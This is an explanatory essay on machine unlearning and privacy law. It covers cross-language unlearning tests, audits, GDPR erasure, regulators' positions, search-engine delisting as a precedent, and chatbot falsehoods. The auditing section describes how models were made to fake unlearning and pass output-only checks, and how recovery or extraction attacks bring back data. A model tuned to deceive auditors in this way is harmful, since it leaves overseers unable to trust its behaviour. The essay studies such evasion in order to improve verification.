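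The biggest obstacle is training the reference model, which takes little compute for TOFU only because fine-tuning added the authors. For a phone number in the original training data of a large commercial model, the company would have to retrain the model without that number, which unlearning is meant to avoid. It could then release the retrained model instead of the unlearned one. The test is therefore most realistic for data that a company added by fine-tuning, such as its own customer records.

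### Passing in English and failing in Hindi

*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, October 2026) shows how much the result can depend on the language of the questions. Lizzo and Heck translated TOFU, made models unlearn 20 authors in one language, and then tested them in others. Their method finds the part of the weights associated with the target facts and subtracts it. The table shows p-values for Llama 3, where anything above 0.1 is a pass.

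| Language of the test | Before unlearning | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | below 0.000001 | 0.257 | 0.00165 |
| Spanish | below 0.000001 | 0.197 | 0.00004 |
| Italian | below 0.000001 | 0.249 | 0.0000009 |
| Hindi, in its own script | below 0.000001 | 0.0396 | 0.154 |
| Hindi, in Latin letters | below 0.000001 | 0.174 | 0.0896 |

The failure in Hindi after unlearning in English is not strong evidence on its own, because even a perfectly retrained model would score below 0.04 at least once in five independent tests about 18% of the time. But another model, Aya 23, gave almost the same result, and the failures after unlearning in Hindi are far too large to be due to chance.

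The first column also suggests that the original model had something to forget in every language. This was unclear in the Microsoft study, where few facts leaked outside English. But a low p-value doesn't show that a user could obtain the answers. Unlearning in Hindi also cut the model's general ability score in English from 0.62 to 0.43, so some of the difference may come from damage to the model. The experiment tested only one method, on made-up facts.

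A company that tested only in English could not support a general claim that its model has forgotten someone. A test suite should cover the languages and scripts in which people are likely to ask, and a court order could specify them. Lizzo and Heck would also add paraphrases and then deliberate attacks. A larger suite must allow for chance failures. At a significance threshold of 0.1, a perfectly retrained model would fail at least one of five independent tests about 41% of the time.

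### What an auditor could establish

The law often accepts reasonable evidence that falls short of proof. Civil courts generally ask which account is more likely, and they rely on business records, expert inspection and penalties for false statements. No company can prove that it has shredded every copy of a paper file either. Thudi and colleagues' argument rules out a certificate based on weights alone, but a court can still consider the evidence it has. The quality of that evidence depends mostly on how much access examiners are given.

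An auditor who sees only a model's outputs is easy to fool. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) made image classifiers give the answers expected after unlearning while leaving their internal processing of images intact. The models passed output-based checks about 97% of the time. Comparing activations before and after the supposed unlearning exposed over 99% of the fakes. A chatbot company could presumably fool an auditor in a similar way with a filter that recognises the claimant's name. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) proposes an internal comparison for language models.

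With the weights, the training data and the logs, an auditor could do much more:

- To check that the company did not use the data, the auditor could search the training set for the number, rerun randomly chosen steps and test whether the batches look like random draws.
- To check that the model does not produce the number, the auditor could bypass any filters and compare the number's probability with those of similar numbers, in several languages.
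- To check that the number is hard to bring back, the auditor could try the known recovery methods and report how much effort each attempt involved.

Together, these checks could make a company's claim that it removed a phone number convincing enough for an ordinary civil case. They would be less reassuring for virology knowledge in an open-weight model, where a single method the auditor hadn't tried could recover the knowledge.

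An auditor can also examine the unlearning method itself. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) trained models repeatedly, each time including a random selection of batches and then unlearning them. They then tried to guess from the finished model which batches had been included. The accuracy of their guesses sets a minimum value for epsilon, which measures how far the method can fall short of retraining. Methods with a mathematical guarantee had very low minimums. Several common methods without one, including gradient ascent, often had minimums above 50, when even an epsilon of 5 can make a guarantee meaningless. The audit can refute a company's claim but cannot confirm it, and the many training runs it requires would be too expensive for a large commercial model.

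Verification can also conflict with deletion. A company that lets an auditor compare the model before and after deletion has to keep the old model and the data it promised to delete, at least until the audit ends. Evidence that lets a person confirm a deletion may also help a stranger work out whose data the company once held. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven methods and found that none could forget well, keep the model useful, resist membership inference and give the user evidence of deletion all at once. The paper proposes building in a signal that only auditors with internal access can read, so the person who asked for deletion would still have to trust the auditor.

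## The right to erasure applied to trained models

To check whether a company has complied with a deletion request, an auditor needs to know what compliance requires. In Europe, the main rule is the right to erasure in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers only personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. If a model contains no personal data, Article 17 gives nobody a claim to have its weights changed. European regulators and California legislators have given different answers on whether models contain personal data.

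### What Article 17 requires

The GDPR calls an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data a controller. A controller must erase a person's data without undue delay if at least one of these grounds applies:

- The controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis.
- The person objects, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue.
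- The controller used the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires erasure.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

A company that scraped a woman's phone number from a web page never asked for her consent, so it will usually rely on "legitimate interest" instead. This legal basis permits the use of data if the company's need for it outweighs the person's interests and rights. To have the number erased, she would therefore have to object or show that the use was unlawful. She would have a strong objection if she were hiding from a stalker.

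The exceptions to the right to erasure protect freedom of expression and information, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, legal claims, and research or archiving that erasure would seriously impair. None is likely to help a company keep a private phone number in its model. The exception for freedom of expression and information would probably defeat a government minister's request to remove a corruption conviction from a chatbot.

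Article 17 has no exception for cost or technical difficulty in a controller's duty to erase its own copy of the data, so on the text alone, premise 6 is no defence. Cost and available technology do limit a related duty, which requires a controller that has published data to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about an erasure request. Cost also matters at enforcement, because a regulator's orders must be proportionate.

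The GDPR doesn't define erasure. In 2018, Austria's data protection authority accepted that a controller can erase data by anonymizing it. If that is right, a company might satisfy Article 17 without strictly removing the data, as long as nobody could link what remained to the person.

### Hamburg's view that models store no personal data

The position most favourable to developers comes from a German regional regulator, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a language model stores no personal data.

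The commissioner argues that a model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which identifies anyone. Training records how tokens relate to each other. For example, "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (as in *Mühe*, German for "effort"). In the commissioner's view, this is a pattern in the German language and contains no information about a woman called Mia Müller.

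For the legal part of the argument, the commissioner compares tokens with coded strings that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those strings is meant to point to a particular person or something that belongs to them. Tokens and the learned relationships between them don't have that purpose, so the commissioner concludes that the information in a model doesn't "relate" to anyone in the legal sense.

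The paper then considers attacks that extract training data. An output may match a real person's details by coincidence, and checking whether it came from the training data requires access to those data. A successful attack also takes expertise, time and money. The Court of Justice disregards means of identification that are illegal or need disproportionate effort, and the commissioner suggests that both could apply to extraction.

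On this view, a person's rights apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not to the model inside it. Simply storing a model on a server falls outside the GDPR. Developers must still follow the law when they train on personal data, but a breach at that stage doesn't make it unlawful for another company to use the finished model. Denmark's authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report.

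A token such as "ller" is not personal data by itself, but this does not show that a model contains no personal data. A database also stores a name as small units that mean nothing separately, and the test is whether someone can recover a fact about a person from the combination. A model that has memorised a woman's phone number contains information about her as well as about language. The paper also argues that a model differs from an encrypted file because no key could restore the full training set. That is true, but the woman's request to erase her number does not depend on whether the rest of the training set can be recovered.

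The argument about effort is also less convincing now. The commissioner discounted a study that had extracted training data for about $200, because the figure left out the researchers' expertise and the work of comparing the outputs with nine terabytes of text. But people can recognise their own phone numbers without that comparison. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues also showed with *Harry Potter* that extraction can be easy, although a private number appears in the training data far less often than a famous book.

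Other lawyers reject Hamburg's framing. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) treats the user's prompt as the means of identification, so whether a model contains personal data depends on whether people are reasonably likely to enter such a prompt in a particular application. *Do LLMs store personal data?*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that storage is the wrong question because the GDPR applies to any processing of personal data, including use and disclosure as well as storage.

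Hamburg's view still fits cases in which a model produces a correct number only by chance.

### The European test, model by model

Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR, rejected a blanket answer. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, and information can relate to a person even when encoded in a form nobody can read directly.

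The EDPB treats a model as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

1. Someone extracts personal data about people in the training set from the model itself.
2. Someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident.

Both likelihoods must be "insignificant", taking into account all the means the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A regulator should consider the training data and method, how the company releases the model, what other information an attacker might have, and how much time and money an attack would take. The company has to supply the evidence. Some models can never pass, such as one fine-tuned on a person's voice to imitate it.

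This test fits the experimental evidence much better than Hamburg's does. The model contains the woman's personal data if an ordinary question reliably brings up her phone number, but probably doesn't if the remaining statistical trace is too weak for anyone to obtain the number, even though a researcher might still call it memorised. The forgotten postcodes that Hu and colleagues recovered are a harder case, because a developer could read them but ordinary chatbot users could not. The test includes the controller's own means, so the result would depend on whether the company was reasonably likely to look for them.

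The test also suggests a standard between removal and suppression. If an operation made the number impossible to obtain by any reasonable means, what remained would arguably no longer be personal data, and the company would not need to recreate the model it would have had without training on the number. A filter probably wouldn't be enough, because someone could still obtain the number from the underlying model.

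The test has three weaknesses. It sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". Its result can change with technology, so a model that passed in 2024 might fail after somebody publishes a better attack. It also applies to the whole model, so a developer who successfully unlearned one woman's number would still have to deal with everyone else's data before claiming that the model was anonymous.

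The opinion treats unlearning mainly as a mitigating measure, which can help a company show that its legitimate interest outweighs the effect on individuals. Other such measures include waiting a reasonable period between collecting data and training on them, so that people can object, and honouring erasure requests even when none of Article 17's grounds applies. A company could also let people report that a model has reproduced their data and explain how to make it happen again, so that engineers can test unlearning methods on a real case. For models already in use, the EDPB mentions techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", a fair description because these techniques may not succeed. All these measures are voluntary and go beyond a company's legal duties, so the opinion doesn't establish that unlearning satisfies Article 17.

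The opinion is firmer about models trained unlawfully. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* lists fines, temporary limits and erasure of the unlawfully processed data among the measures open to regulators. The people concerned can also request erasure under Article 17 (Velli, 2024). The opinion allows a regulator to order the erasure of the whole dataset, or even the model, if erasing part of the dataset is impossible and the order is proportionate. The regulator may consider whether the company could correct the violation by retraining the model.

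If a company trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation. The company could still face a fine for the training, but it would keep a model improved by the unlawfully processed data. Yoon, Jun and No's example of the rival's mathematics solutions illustrates the same problem.

### California's answer in AB 1008

Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) reported that Hamburg's finding had intensified an international debate about personal data in AI models. The following month, California adopted nearly the opposite position in AB 1008. The law, which took effect in January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy act to list the formats in which personal information can exist, including compressed and encrypted files and AI systems that are "capable of outputting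 personal information".

Under AB 1008, information can still be personal after training has turned it into weights, but the law doesn't specify how to delete it. California's privacy regulations let a business answer a deletion request by permanently erasing the information, making it impossible to link to the consumer, or merging it into group data. The second option resembles Austria's view of anonymisation and might allow very robust suppression.

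The word "capable" is also difficult to apply. Read literally, it covers every language model, because any of them could produce any phone number by chance. But the law refers to AI systems, and a system includes the filters around a model. A company could argue that a good enough filter makes its system incapable of outputting the number, so the system no longer contains it. A court might well reject that argument, since the company could switch the filter off.

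California's general deletion right is narrower than Europe's. It covers only information that a business collected from the consumer, and its definition of personal information excludes much of what is publicly available. A plumber who put a phone number on a public website would probably have no claim against a company that scraped it, but a customer who typed a private number into a chatbot would have a much better claim if the developer trained on the conversation.

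### One phone number under each reading

Suppose a woman's private number appeared on a few web pages, a company trained a model on those pages, and she has a valid ground for asking the company to erase the number.

| Reading | Does the model contain the number? | What would the company have to do to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Commissioner | No | Nothing, but it must deal with the number in the chatbot's inputs and outputs |
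| EDPB | Yes, if someone could obtain it by means reasonably likely to be used | Erase it or, arguably, make it impossible to obtain by those means |
| California | Yes, if the AI system is capable of outputting it | Delete it, but only if she gave it to the company and it isn't publicly available |

Under both European readings, the right to erasure covers the training set. If the company has kept the scraped pages, it can search them for her number and delete it. Deleting it doesn't change the current model, but it keeps the number out of the next one.

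To do that, the company has to find every copy. It can search for a phone number by its format, but people also write numbers with country codes, brackets or words, and some appear only in scanned images. Suppose the number is on 60 pages and the search has a 90% chance of finding each copy. The search will miss six on average, and the probability of finding all 60 is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. Even with a 99% chance of finding each copy, the probability of finding all 60 is only about 55%.

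A request to erase everything about her is much harder to fulfil. Other people share her name, and some pages will describe her without naming her, perhaps as "the vet on Mill Lane". A page about a family dispute contains her relatives' data too, and they may want it kept. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft adopted for consultation in July 2026, accept that a company may struggle to determine which people's data a scraped dataset contains. If a company has no need to identify people, the GDPR doesn't require it to collect more information to answer their requests, although a person can volunteer it. To have her data erased, she might therefore have to send the company her old addresses, usernames and maiden name, some of which the company may never have had.

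Searching the training set also can't find facts that the model has inferred. The EDPB warns that a model may combine data about a person with other information to draw new conclusions about them. If a model correctly infers a person's employer from several pages, and no document states it, there is no obvious forget set. Premise 2 is therefore reasonable for a particular phone number, but not for the full range of what a model might reveal about a person.

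### The Digital Omnibus and sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of special categories of data unless a listed exception applies. These categories include information about a person's health, ethnic origin, political opinions or sexual orientation. The rule is hard to follow when training a model on web pages, which are full of such information. The Court of Justice has held that if a company collects a mixed dataset in bulk and can't separate the items, a single sensitive item triggers the prohibition. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, an October 2026 comparison of British and European guidance, calls this a known problem without a solution, because none of the exceptions fits model development well.

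The European Commission proposed one in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. It would add an exception for developing and operating AI, subject to a new Article 9(5) with three duties:

1. The controller takes measures to avoid collecting sensitive data.
2. If it nevertheless finds such data in a dataset or a model, it removes them.
3. If removal would take disproportionate effort, it effectively protects the data from being used to produce outputs and from disclosure to others.

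A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, gives "re-engineering" the model as the main example of disproportionate effort. The second duty is realistic for a dataset, but for a large language model it would mean retraining. Although Article 9(5) would require removal by default, most trained models would therefore fall under the exception, which requires suppression instead.

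The third duty could still be demanding if regulators interpreted "effectively" strictly. Unlearning alone would not meet it, given how often prompts recovered unlearned facts in Microsoft's tests. The developer of a hosted model could add filters and keep testing them, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot make users keep a filter. If the weights contain someone's diagnosis in recoverable form, publishing them also arguably discloses the diagnosis.

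A phone number is not sensitive data in this sense, unless its context reveals something like a medical condition. Article 9(5) would also leave Article 17 unchanged, so a person could still object to the use of her data. But it would legalize some processing, which would weaken one ground for erasure. Regulators might also struggle to demand that a company remove a phone number from a model's weights if a filter were legally sufficient for a diagnosis.

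The EDPB's draft guidelines reach a similar result under existing law. They draw on a ruling about search-engine delisting, in which the Court of Justice applied Article 9 to search engines only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". For sensitive data that a company collects unintentionally, the EDPB would accept a combination of filtering data before training, quickly deleting sensitive data from datasets, testing whether it can be extracted from the model, and filtering outputs. It says companies should consider unlearning in the longer term, and that methods able to "guarantee deletion" could one day replace filters or retraining.

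*Regulating the irreversible* (2026), a post on the law firm Squire Patton Boggs's blog Privacy World, objects that a search engine can remove a result for one person in a way that the person can verify, whereas a model can't remove that person's data at all. A filter leaves the data in the weights, so the firm argues that it doesn't reduce the interference with the person's rights. The first point is good, but the second goes too far. A diagnosis does most of its harm when somebody reads it, so a filter that prevents this protects the person considerably. The objection is much stronger for open-weight models, where anyone can remove the filter.

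The best argument for Article 9(5) is that nobody who trains on large parts of the web can fully comply with the present prohibition. Because every such developer breaks it, regulators have little basis for distinguishing careful companies from careless ones. They could at least check whether a company had met a duty to filter, remove and protect. Legislation would also provide a firmer legal basis than an analogy with search engines.

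On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed their position on the wider data-protection proposal (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The privacy organisation noyb responded two days later with *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies* (2026). It mainly criticises a neighbouring provision, Article 88c in the Commission's proposal and 88bis in the Council's text. According to noyb, companies could generally assume a legitimate interest whenever they use personal data "in the context of AI", including decades-old data about people who were never their customers. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls this a free transfer of Europeans' data to AI companies.

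That provision would make it harder for a person to get her data erased by arguing that a company trained on it unlawfully. She would have to rely mostly on her right to object. The Commission's version would make that right unconditional, but noyb says the Council's text refers to the existing right, which applies only in specific cases. Article 17 would still exist and companies already rely on legitimate interest, so noyb exaggerates when it claims that companies could do basically anything. But the change would put more of the work on individuals, who often don't know that a company has their data. Parliament and the Council must agree on a common text before any of it becomes law.

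### What regulators accept in practice

European regulators have concentrated on what companies do before training. The EDPB concedes in its draft guidelines that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" once it is trained. It recommends filtering out phone numbers by their format during collection and suggests an opt-out list for people who don't want companies to scrape their data. Unlike the opt-out list, the filter would also protect the phone numbers of people who have never heard of the model or the list.

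Many of the largest companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so its regulator matters most for them. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, covers its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025. This supervision is voluntary and separate from formal inquiries, and is meant to influence a product's design before the company starts using personal data. The report's observations on AI include separate chapters on the right to object and on data minimisation, but none on erasure. This emphasis makes sense, because an objection before training can keep data out of a model, while an erasure request after training involves all the difficulties of unlearning.

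In October 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator for Britain's version of the GDPR, announced that ten developers had changed or promised to change their data-protection practices. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The commitments include better ways for people to exercise their rights, but the examples in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* concern transparency. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who don't use its products, and Apple promised more detail about its safety measures and exclusion filters. Neither example shows that a company can remove a person's data from a trained model.

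The ICO acknowledges that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with the law, and it has raised the problem with the government. It also warns that people can extract training data such as email signatures and passwords, so it evidently doesn't share Hamburg's confidence that extraction is too difficult to matter. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the ICO was earlier concerned that developers often ignored people's requests and failed to build systems that could answer them, problems that arise before the limits of unlearning become relevant.

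France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, offers the most practical guidance on handling requests about an existing model. Its 2025 recommendations advise developers to query the model with details the person provides, to find out what it has memorised about them. If the model contains their data, the developer should retrain it unless that would be disproportionate. Developers can save money by collecting requests and retraining periodically. If retraining would be disproportionate, they can filter the model's outputs instead, as long as the filters are effective and robust. The CNIL prefers general rules that block certain kinds of personal data over a blacklist of everyone who has complained, which would itself be a sensitive file.

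For the woman with the phone number, this would mean that the developer adds a filter against private phone numbers now, deletes the number or the pages containing it from the training set, and produces a model without the number at the next retraining. That is a sensible compromise for a hosted chatbot. For models that developers distribute to others, the CNIL suggests contracts that require users to switch to updated versions. These might work with a few business customers, but they would be very hard to enforce against thousands of anonymous people who have downloaded the weights.

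## Search-engine delisting as a precedent for suppression

Search engines have used a form of suppression called delisting since 2014. When Google grants a person's request, it stops showing a link in results for that person's name, but the linked page stays online. If delisting satisfies European law for search engines, a developer could argue that an output filter should be enough for a chatbot. Premise 3, which requires removal, would then no longer prevent the developer from relying on a filter.

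### What the Court required in *Google Spain*

A Google search for Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer, led to a 1998 newspaper notice of a property auction to recover his social security debts, according to the barristers' chambers 5RB. He complained to Spain's data protection agency about the newspaper and Google, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice as *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014).

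Google argued that the complainant should go to the newspaper, because a publisher is responsible for making information public and can judge whether publishing it is lawful. The Court disagreed, holding that a search engine's operator is a controller in its own right because the search engine collects, stores and organises personal data. The search engine also adds to the harm, because anyone who searches for a person's name gets a structured overview of that person's life that would otherwise be very hard to assemble. The operator must therefore remove a link from the results for a person's name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive, even if it is true and the newspaper published it lawfully. The person's rights normally outweigh the public's interest in finding the page by searching for that name, though not always if the person plays a role in public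 life.

Costeja González, three governments and the European Commission had argued that a regulator could order Google to withdraw such information from its indexes. The Court's ruling covers only the results of a search for a person's name. Google could keep the page in its index and show it in other searches, such as one for old property auctions.

### Three later rulings

*An Accurate Thumbnail of European Data Protection and Search Engine Indexing?* counts four rulings on search indexing by the Court's Grand Chamber up to 2022, all of which start from the analysis in *Google Spain*. The right to delisting is now based on Article 17 of the GDPR.

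*GC and Others* (2019) concerned sensitive data, such as political opinions and criminal convictions. The Court held that the legal restrictions on such data apply to a search engine only after someone makes a request, because the operator is responsible for displaying the link and not for what the page contains. Google therefore does not have to check every page before indexing it. According to the Court's press release, *The prohibition on processing certain categories of sensitive personal data* (2019), after a request Google may keep a link to sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary for users' freedom of information. Even when a link to an old criminal case may stay, Google must rearrange the results so that pages showing the current legal position come first.

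France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Google €100,000 for refusing to delist links on every version of its search engine worldwide. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the EU Court of Justice held that EU law requires delisting only on the versions for the member states. Google must also prevent people in the EU who search for the person's name from reaching the links or, "at the very least", seriously discourage them. A national regulator or court may still order worldwide delisting after weighing the rights involved.

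Two managers of an investment group brought the fourth case, *TU and RE v Google*, saying that articles criticising its business were wrong. The Court's summary, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022), explains that the person requesting delisting has to show that a significant part of the page is manifestly inaccurate, using evidence they can reasonably find. They don't need a court judgment against the publisher, but Google doesn't have to investigate for them. If the error isn't obvious from their evidence, Google may refuse, and they can then go to a regulator or a court.

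The managers also objected to thumbnail photographs of themselves in Google's image results. The Court held that these must be assessed separately, because a thumbnail appears without the article that gave the photograph its context.

### Who decides, and how often they agree

Google makes the first decision on a delisting request. In *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, the company says it reviews each request manually. For example, it agreed to delist 12 pages about a former student whose fraternity invitation had quoted banned nationalist lyrics. The invitation led to legal proceedings, which the authorities later dropped. Google refused to delist 11 pages about a politician's allegedly illegal professional practice.

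Between May 2014 and May 2019, about 502,000 requesters asked Google to delist some 3.2 million web addresses, according to *Insights about the first three years of the right to be forgotten*. Google judged that 45% of the addresses, about 1.4 million, met the criteria. *Five years of the right to be forgotten* reports that 84% of the addresses came from private individuals. 1,000 requesters, many of them law firms and reputation-management services, accounted for 16%.

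Those figures are old, but they give a rough idea of the demand a chatbot developer might face. They average about 275 requesters and 1,750 web addresses a day. No developer could retrain a large model that often. More than half of the addresses failed the test, so someone would also have to decide which requests justified changing the model.

The quality of these decisions is in dispute. In October 2026, a court in Milan ruled against Google in a case brought by members of Algopolio, a digital rights association. Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*, citing the news agency ANSA, reports that Google's standardised, automated replies did not adequately comply with the GDPR. Google must let people attach supporting documents and must give understandable, case-specific reasons for each refusal, according to D'Enrico's *Diritto all'oblio, Google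 deve cambiare procedura* (2026). The court set a deadline of 15 November 2026 and a penalty of €20,000 for each day of delay. A Google spokesperson quoted in Sky TG24's *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google* (2026) said that dedicated teams carefully examine every case and that the company would appeal.

The order follows naturally from *TU and RE*, since a person who must prove that a page is wrong needs a way to submit the proof. A chatbot developer who relied on delisting as a precedent would presumably have to provide one too, and an automated form that returns a standard refusal would not be enough.

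### How outsiders can identify delisted links

Other people can notice that a page has been delisted. Suppose a newspaper article names two drivers in a crash. If the article comes up in a search for one driver's name but not for the other's, the second driver probably asked Google to delist it. Software could run this comparison across a newspaper's whole archive.

In *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media* (2016), Xue, Magno and colleagues examined 283 known delisted pages from British media and worked out who had made the request in 80 cases. They also found two delisted links that were not previously known. The experiment was small and covered only news pages, but the requesters were exposed because of how delisting works, since it leaves the page online and available through other searches. A chatbot that refuses to discuss one particular person could attract attention in the same way,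 whereas a filter that blocks all private phone numbers would not, because it treats everyone alike.

### The argument from search to chatbots

The argument for treating an output filter like delisting has three steps:

- The Court accepted suppression for search engines.
- A chatbot resembles a search engine in the ways that mattered to the Court.
- An output filter does for a chatbot what delisting does for a search engine.

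Conclusion: a developer who filters a chatbot's outputs satisfies the right to erasure.

Delisting is largely suppression rather than deletion. *Google v CNIL* records that all versions of the search engine draw on common databases and a common index, so a link that disappears in Paris can still appear in New York. Google could presumably delete the page from its index easily, but the Court didn't require even that. *Google Spain* nevertheless calls the removal of a link from the results erasure. Google had to stop connecting a page to a name, and delisting achieves this within the EU. The index entry also has other legitimate uses, such as helping a historian find property auctions, whereas a private phone number in a model's weights has hardly any use except the one its owner objects to.

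The second step is weaker. A chatbot asked about a private person can combine scattered facts into a profile, the danger the Court saw in name searches. This resemblance is a good reason to give chatbot developers duties, but it doesn't show that those duties should be as limited as a search engine's. The Court could leave the newspaper's page alone because Google only pointed to it, whereas a model writes the statement itself, often without a source the reader can check or a publisher who could correct it.

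The Court's treatment of thumbnails suggests that this difference matters. When Google displayed a photograph apart from its article, the Court required Google to justify the display by the information in the photograph itself. A chatbot's sentence about someone seems more like a thumbnail than a link.

Some chatbots also search the web and cite the pages they find. Delisting fits these chatbots well, because the developer can exclude a page from what the chatbot retrieves for questions about a particular person. But this does not change what the model learned in training.

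A developer might reply that a search engine's duties extend only as far as its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", and that no one is capable of removing one person's data from a trained model. The EDPB's draft guidelines show that regulators are willing to apply the phrase to AI. In *GC and Others*, however, the court used it to determine that Google had to act only after a request. Google was always able to delist the results itself. Excusing a company because it built a product from which it cannot remove data would extend the court's reasoning considerably.

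### What a filter would have to do

A search engine delists a page by matching two fixed items, a name and a web address. When the query contains the name, it leaves the address out of the results. A chatbot filter has to recognise information however the model words it. A phone number can be written in a limited number of ways, but Costeja González's debts could come up as "he once had to sell property to pay the state", in any language. If 1,000 questions prompted answers like that and the filter missed 1% of them, the chatbot would reveal the debts about ten times. Bogen and colleagues doubt that output filters will ever produce perfect legal compliance.

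Critics of the analogy can also object that delisting covers only name searches, while a user can prompt a chatbot in endless ways. But the Court accepted that a delisted page may still appear in other searches, so a page delisted for a vet's name may still come up for "vet on Mill Lane". By the same standard, a filter would only have to work when the user names the person, and it would only have to "seriously discourage" people from getting around it. If a user got past it only after an hour of constructing clever prompts, that might not count against the developer. However, a filter that failed as often as the unlearning methods in Microsoft's prompt tests would discourage nobody. It is also harder to tell whether a conversation is about a named person than whether a search query is, because the user may have given the name ten messages earlier or in an uploaded document.

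A chatbot's filter is also harder to check than a delisting. A person can confirm a delisting by searching for their own name. To check a chatbot, they would have to try many prompts, each several times, because its answers vary.

A filter aimed at particular facts needs a list of what it hides, just as Google has to record which web addresses to leave out of searches for which names. But Google's list can point to a page without repeating what is on it, whereas a filter's list may have to contain a phone number or describe someone's debts. The general rule that the CNIL prefers avoids such a list for phone numbers. No general rule would work for old debts, since the public may have good reason to know about a finance minister's. Somebody would have to judge each case, as Google's reviewers do.

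The developer's best argument is consistency. It would be odd to require a company to retrain a model at enormous cost to remove a fact that a search engine may keep in its index and show to anyone who searches without the person's name. Most of the harm comes from strangers finding the information, and a good filter prevents much of that.

The best answer for a person who wants her phone number removed from a model's weights is that the Court limited the remedy to protect publishers and readers, and neither group needs the number to be there. The Court also did not say that delisting a link would erase the newspaper's copy. Under the EDPB's test, a model still contains her number if someone could obtain it by means reasonably likely to be used, even if a filter blocks it from the output.

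Her answer is better on what Article 17 requires for the model itself. But the developer's argument is fairly strong for the chatbot's answers, and a court could reasonably order a filter based on the search rulings. In *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026) likewise propose making unlearning, which they define to include suppression, part of a broader set of privacy measures.

### Models that nobody operates centrally

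All four rulings assume an operator who receives requests and controls what users see. The publisher of an open-weight model can't control what users see from copies they have downloaded. Each company that runs a copy could add its own filter, but the person seeking suppression would have to find each company and repeat the request. Someone who runs the model privately on a laptop might never hear of the request.

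The reasoning in *Google Spain* counts against extending the analogy to open-weight models. The Court allowed people to go directly to the search engine partly because having to pursue each publisher first would not protect them effectively, since websites can easily copy information from one another and many publishers are outside the reach of EU law. Google was a single company that could make the information much harder to find throughout the EU at once. With an open-weight model, many people hold copies, so the person faces the same problem the Court tried to solve for Costeja González.

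## Correcting false statements about real people

Delisting hides information that may well be true. When a chatbot makes a false statement about someone, that person may want it to give the right answer as well as stop repeating the false one. European law lets people have inaccurate data about them corrected, and American law lets them sue over false statements that harm their reputation. Whether a developer can correct a model depends largely on how the false statement arose.

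### Learned, outdated and invented statements

If a blog post wrongly says that Anna Berg, an imaginary vet, lost her licence, a chatbot trained on that post might repeat the claim. Because this error has a source, the developer can delete the post and its copies from the training set so that the next model doesn't learn from them, and Berg can ask the blogger for a correction.

The chatbot might instead name a clinic that she left last year. The pages behind this answer were accurate when they were written and are still good evidence of where she used to work. Deleting them would remove that evidence without teaching the model where she works now, so the developer has to add something, such as a newer page.

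A chatbot might state that Anna Berg, a vet, went to prison for fraud, although no document contains that claim. If the model gives a 2% probability to continuations about a crime after "Anna Berg is a vet who", about one user in 50 will get one. Once the answer contains the word "fraud", mentions of a trial and a prison sentence become likely, because true news stories about fraud usually continue that way. The software assembles the story while it answers, and the next user may read instead that she won a prize.

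No training document contains the invented story about the woman, so the forget set is empty and even exact unlearning would change nothing. Deleting every page that mentions her could make matters worse, since a model trained on less information about her would have to make up more. The model learned the pattern behind the story from accurate articles about other people's crimes, which the developer has good reason to keep. The only record of the statement is in the conversation log, which the company can delete, but that doesn't change the model.

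Some models guess far more than others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it fails to answer a factual question correctly. In November 2026 it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its figures from late October were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

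These are not overall error rates, because a model that has learned more facts has less need to guess. But a model has learned almost nothing about most private people, so it could only guess at the answers to nearly all questions about them. However, the test covers general knowledge, and developers may have trained their models to be more careful about individuals.

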